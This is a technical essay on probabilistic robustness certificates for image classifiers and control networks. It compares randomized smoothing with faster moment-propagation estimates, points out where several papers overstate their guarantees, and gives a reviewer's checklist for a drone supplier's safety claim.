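The word "certified" appears most often in work on randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier returns the class that the original network gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ perturbs the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the top class wins with probability at least $p > 1/2$, then no perturbation shorter than

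$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

changes the smoothed classifier's answer. The theorem holds for any network, but $p$ must be a genuine lower limit on the top class's probability. This is the violation-probability problem again, with "the label stays the same" as the requirement.

The standard procedure runs the network on up to 100,000 noisy copies of each image, counts how often it predicts the top class, and computes a lower confidence limit from the count, so the certificate is a statistical confidence bound. *RRISE* (2026) puts the computation for 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image, which makes a formula that needs only one or two runs attractive.

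If $m$ and $s$ are the propagated mean and standard deviation of the gap between the two highest scores, the Gaussian estimate of $p$ is $\Phi(m/s)$. Substituting this into the theorem gives $R = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(\Phi(m/s)) = \sigma m/s$, which has no upper limit. If the mean gap is ten standard deviations, then $R = 10\sigma$, which implies that noise changes the label less than once in $10^{23}$ runs. With 100,000 runs that all agree, sampling supports a radius of at most $3.8\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence. Claiming a larger radius from that many runs requires an additional assumption.

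*Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh, 2021) calls $\sigma m/s$ a certified radius but uses it only in the training loss. The formula is useful there because it can be differentiated, unlike a count of how often a class wins. The reported radii come from the 2019 sampling procedure, run with its original code. An error in the propagated moments can therefore make the trained network worse, but it can't make its certificate invalid.

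On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, training was up to five times faster than with MACER, an earlier method that samples during training. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the average certified radius was smaller, at 0.543 against 0.726 for MACER. On ImageNet, training was 1.5 times faster and the radius was slightly larger (0.560 against 0.553).

Zhen and colleagues also describe their propagated covariance as an upper bound. In an 18-layer network, the tracked values exceeded the sampled ones at all five layers they list, by 5% at the first and 79% at the thirteenth. Overestimating the variance makes the estimated radius smaller, which is the safe direction. But the bound does not hold in general. Their rule for the ReLU leaves the covariance matrix unchanged on the grounds that a ReLU never increases a variance, which is true of a single neuron but not of a sum of neurons. For example,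 if $x$ is standard normal, the pre-activations $x$ and $-x$ add up to 0, but their ReLU outputs add up to $|x|$, which has a variance of 0.363.

### A confidence bound on the wrong distribution

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) use propagated moments to compute the certificate in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. They run the network once, linearise everything before the last layer, and obtain an approximate Gaussian for the scores. They then replace the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. They draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet, count how often the top class comes first, and apply the usual binomial formula to the count to get what they call a "statistically valid lower bound".

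The lower bound is valid for the Dirichlet distribution. It accounts for the error from drawing a finite number of samples, which takes almost no computation to reduce, but not for the difference between the Dirichlet and the network. The paper's main theorem limits the error of replacing the Gaussian with the Dirichlet, up to an unspecified constant, but doesn't cover the linearisation.

Their own results suggest this difference is very large. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images each method certified at $\sigma = 0.5$, for networks trained without noise.

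| Radius | Top-class probability required | Sampling the network | Sampling the Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 50% | 8.4% | 85.4% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 0.8% | 81.1% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 75.2% |

According to the last row, the network picks the right class in at least 97.7% of noisy runs for three quarters of the images. When the network ran 100,000 times on noisy versions of each image, none of the images met that standard. That many runs measure the probability to within about half a percentage point, so sampling error can't explain the gap. The method also treats the last layer's weights as random, so it smooths a slightly different classifier, but this seems very unlikely to turn 0% into 75%.

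The likely cause is the linearisation, which sets the mean scores to those of the clean image and so misses that noise of this size destroys the network's accuracy. Most of the extra certificates are probably wrong, though Lin and colleagues present the gap as stronger certified robustness. They also criticise an earlier fast method, which trains a second network to predict the counts, for "lacking formal guarantees", but their own method lacks them too.

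*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) handles a related problem more carefully, because one of its proofs separates the "true and learnt certificate" and analyses the gap between them. However, the bounds are in order notation, so someone who has only the learnt certificate still needs the constants to get a numerical bound.

### Proved bounds with a random input

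Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, combine a random input with a real proof. Existing verifiers can compute a linear function $a \cdot x + d$ that provably lies below the network's margin, the score of the correct class minus that of a rival, for every input within $\varepsilon$ of a given image in each pixel. If the noise never leaves this region, the margin is positive whenever the linear function is. The problem then reduces to a weighted sum of noise values. For independent, symmetric noise of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel, Hoeffding's inequality gives

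$$P(\text{margin} \le 0) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\varepsilon^2\|a\|^2}\right),$$

where $\mu \ge 0$ is the value of the linear function at the clean image and $\|a\|$ is the length of the vector $a$. This is a sound bound for the network in hand, and a program can compute every term. No step assumes that a hidden layer is Gaussian.

A network with two layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST digits tolerated noise of 0.032 per pixel when every input in the region had to be safe, and 0.056 when only 99.99% of noisy inputs had to be. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the same relaxation raised the tolerated noise by only about 11%.

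Weng and colleagues' Gaussian version has a gap, which they mark with an ≈ sign, because Gaussian noise can leave the region where the linear function is valid. They limit its standard deviation to $\varepsilon/3$ so that 99.7% of it stays inside, but that figure is for a single pixel. If the noise is independent across the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, all of them stay inside with probability $0.9973^{784}$, or about 12%. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the probability is 0.025%. A sound version would add the probability of leaving the region to the bound. To keep that probability below 1 in 10,000 for 784 pixels, the region would have to extend 5.3 standard deviations in each direction instead of 3.

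They also describe the result as holding with "at least a 99.99% confidence", but the 99.99% is a probability over the noise, and an attacker who chooses the perturbation can choose one from the other 0.01%. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, by contrast, the confidence level refers to the samples used to estimate each neuron's range. The paper describes its method as preserving soundness at that level, so any report of the result has to include the level.

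*Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) derives sound bounds on the probability of a safe output, as Li and colleagues do, but it propagates imprecisely known distributions and the dependence between them. The method has no implementation yet, so nobody knows whether its bounds would be tight enough to use.

### A guarantee on average over inputs

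Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the smoothing certificate, which takes a lot of computation, with a score that takes little. They approve an input when its score exceeds a threshold, which they set using unlabelled calibration images from the same source as the future ones. The method guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs have their label changed by a perturbation and are still approved.

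On ImageNet, for perturbations of length 0.14, sampling certified 70.1% of images, using 1,950 runs per image for the certificate. The proxy approved 56.1% with one run per image, and its reported error was 2.3%. In their results table, Zargarbashi and colleagues label each method's guarantee as pointwise (for each input) or marginal (on average), a practice other authors could copy.

The marginal guarantee is much weaker. The 5% is a share of all inputs, so up to 8.9% of the approved ones could be false approvals. These false approvals could all come from one class, and the rate can exceed 5% for an unlucky calibration set. But the scheme works with any score that approves fewer inputs as the threshold rises. A propagated margin should qualify, which would attach a proved statement to a propagated estimate with no need to prove anything about the Gaussian assumption.

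### The case for estimates

People who use moment estimates in safety work often don't need a proof. Wright and colleagues compare these estimates with adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack. They call adversarial accuracy "a coarse and sometimes misleading measure of robustness" because it depends on which attacks the tester picks. Propagated moments instead summarise the effect of a whole noise distribution, and Bibi and colleagues had earlier used them to find which pixels a network is most sensitive to.

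Control systems need an answer at every time step. In Kuang and Lin's filtering work, better state estimates also improved the feedback control that relied on them. Speed matters on small devices too. Lin and colleagues report that certifying one image by sampling took 691 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, compared with 1.4 seconds for their method. An uncertainty score computed in 1.4 seconds can be useful even if it is not a certificate.

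Estimates are also useful for choosing which operating points to check with a stronger method. At the speeds Kuang and Lin measured on their five-layer network, moment matching would screen 10,000 operating points in about 15 minutes, while 65,536 sampled runs at each point would take five hours. An engineer could then sample or verify the hundred points with the worst estimates. A wrong estimate wastes some of that effort or, more seriously, leaves a dangerous point off the list. The final claim should therefore cover only the points the engineer sampled or verified.

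### Questions for a reviewer

Suppose a supplier claims: "We verified in closed form that sensor noise pushes the drone's tilt command above 30 degrees with probability below one in a million. Exact moment propagation gives a mean of 18 degrees and a standard deviation of 2.4, and we confirmed both with 10,000 Monte Carlo runs." The network has three hidden layers. The 30-degree limit is five standard deviations above the mean, so the supplier has computed $\Phi(-5)$, or 0.00000029.

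1. What is random? Here it is only the sensor noise, which the supplier assumes to be Gaussian, around one flight state. The claim doesn't cover other states, wind, or a faulty sensor.
2. Which quantity does the proof cover? The closed forms are exact only for the first of the three hidden layers, so the supplier has proved nothing about the 30-degree limit.
3. Does the guarantee hold for this network and this input, or on average? The supplier used the drone's actual weights, which is right. A theorem about the average error over random networks wouldn't help, and a marginal guarantee would leave open whether this flight state is one of the failures.
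4. Are the constants explicit? An error "of order $\varepsilon^4$" can't be compared with a limit in degrees. The reviewer should ask for the error as a number.
5. Did the test reach the tail, and did it run the real network? With no violations, 10,000 runs show with 99% confidence that the probability is below 0.00046, which is about 1,600 times the estimate. If the runs sampled a fitted distribution instead of the network, they show nothing about the network.
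6. What happens if the Gaussian assumption fails? Suppose that in one run in 5,000, the noise switches a group of neurons and the command jumps to 35 degrees. The violation probability is then 0.0002, about 700 times the estimate. These jumps raise the standard deviation by only about 0.5%, and 10,000 runs miss all of them 14% of the time, so the supplier could have seen exactly the results it reported. Even if the mean and variance were exact, Cantelli's inequality would guarantee only that the probability is at most 1 in 26.

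The supplier could defend a narrower claim: "At this flight state, with Gaussian sensor noise, we estimate a violation probability of about 0.0000003. This estimate has no error bound. We saw no violation in 10,000 runs, so the probability is below 0.05% with 99% confidence." The supplier could also test the original claim of one in a million by plain sampling. Supporting it at the same confidence would take 4.6 million runs without a violation, or about 77 minutes at a millisecond per run.
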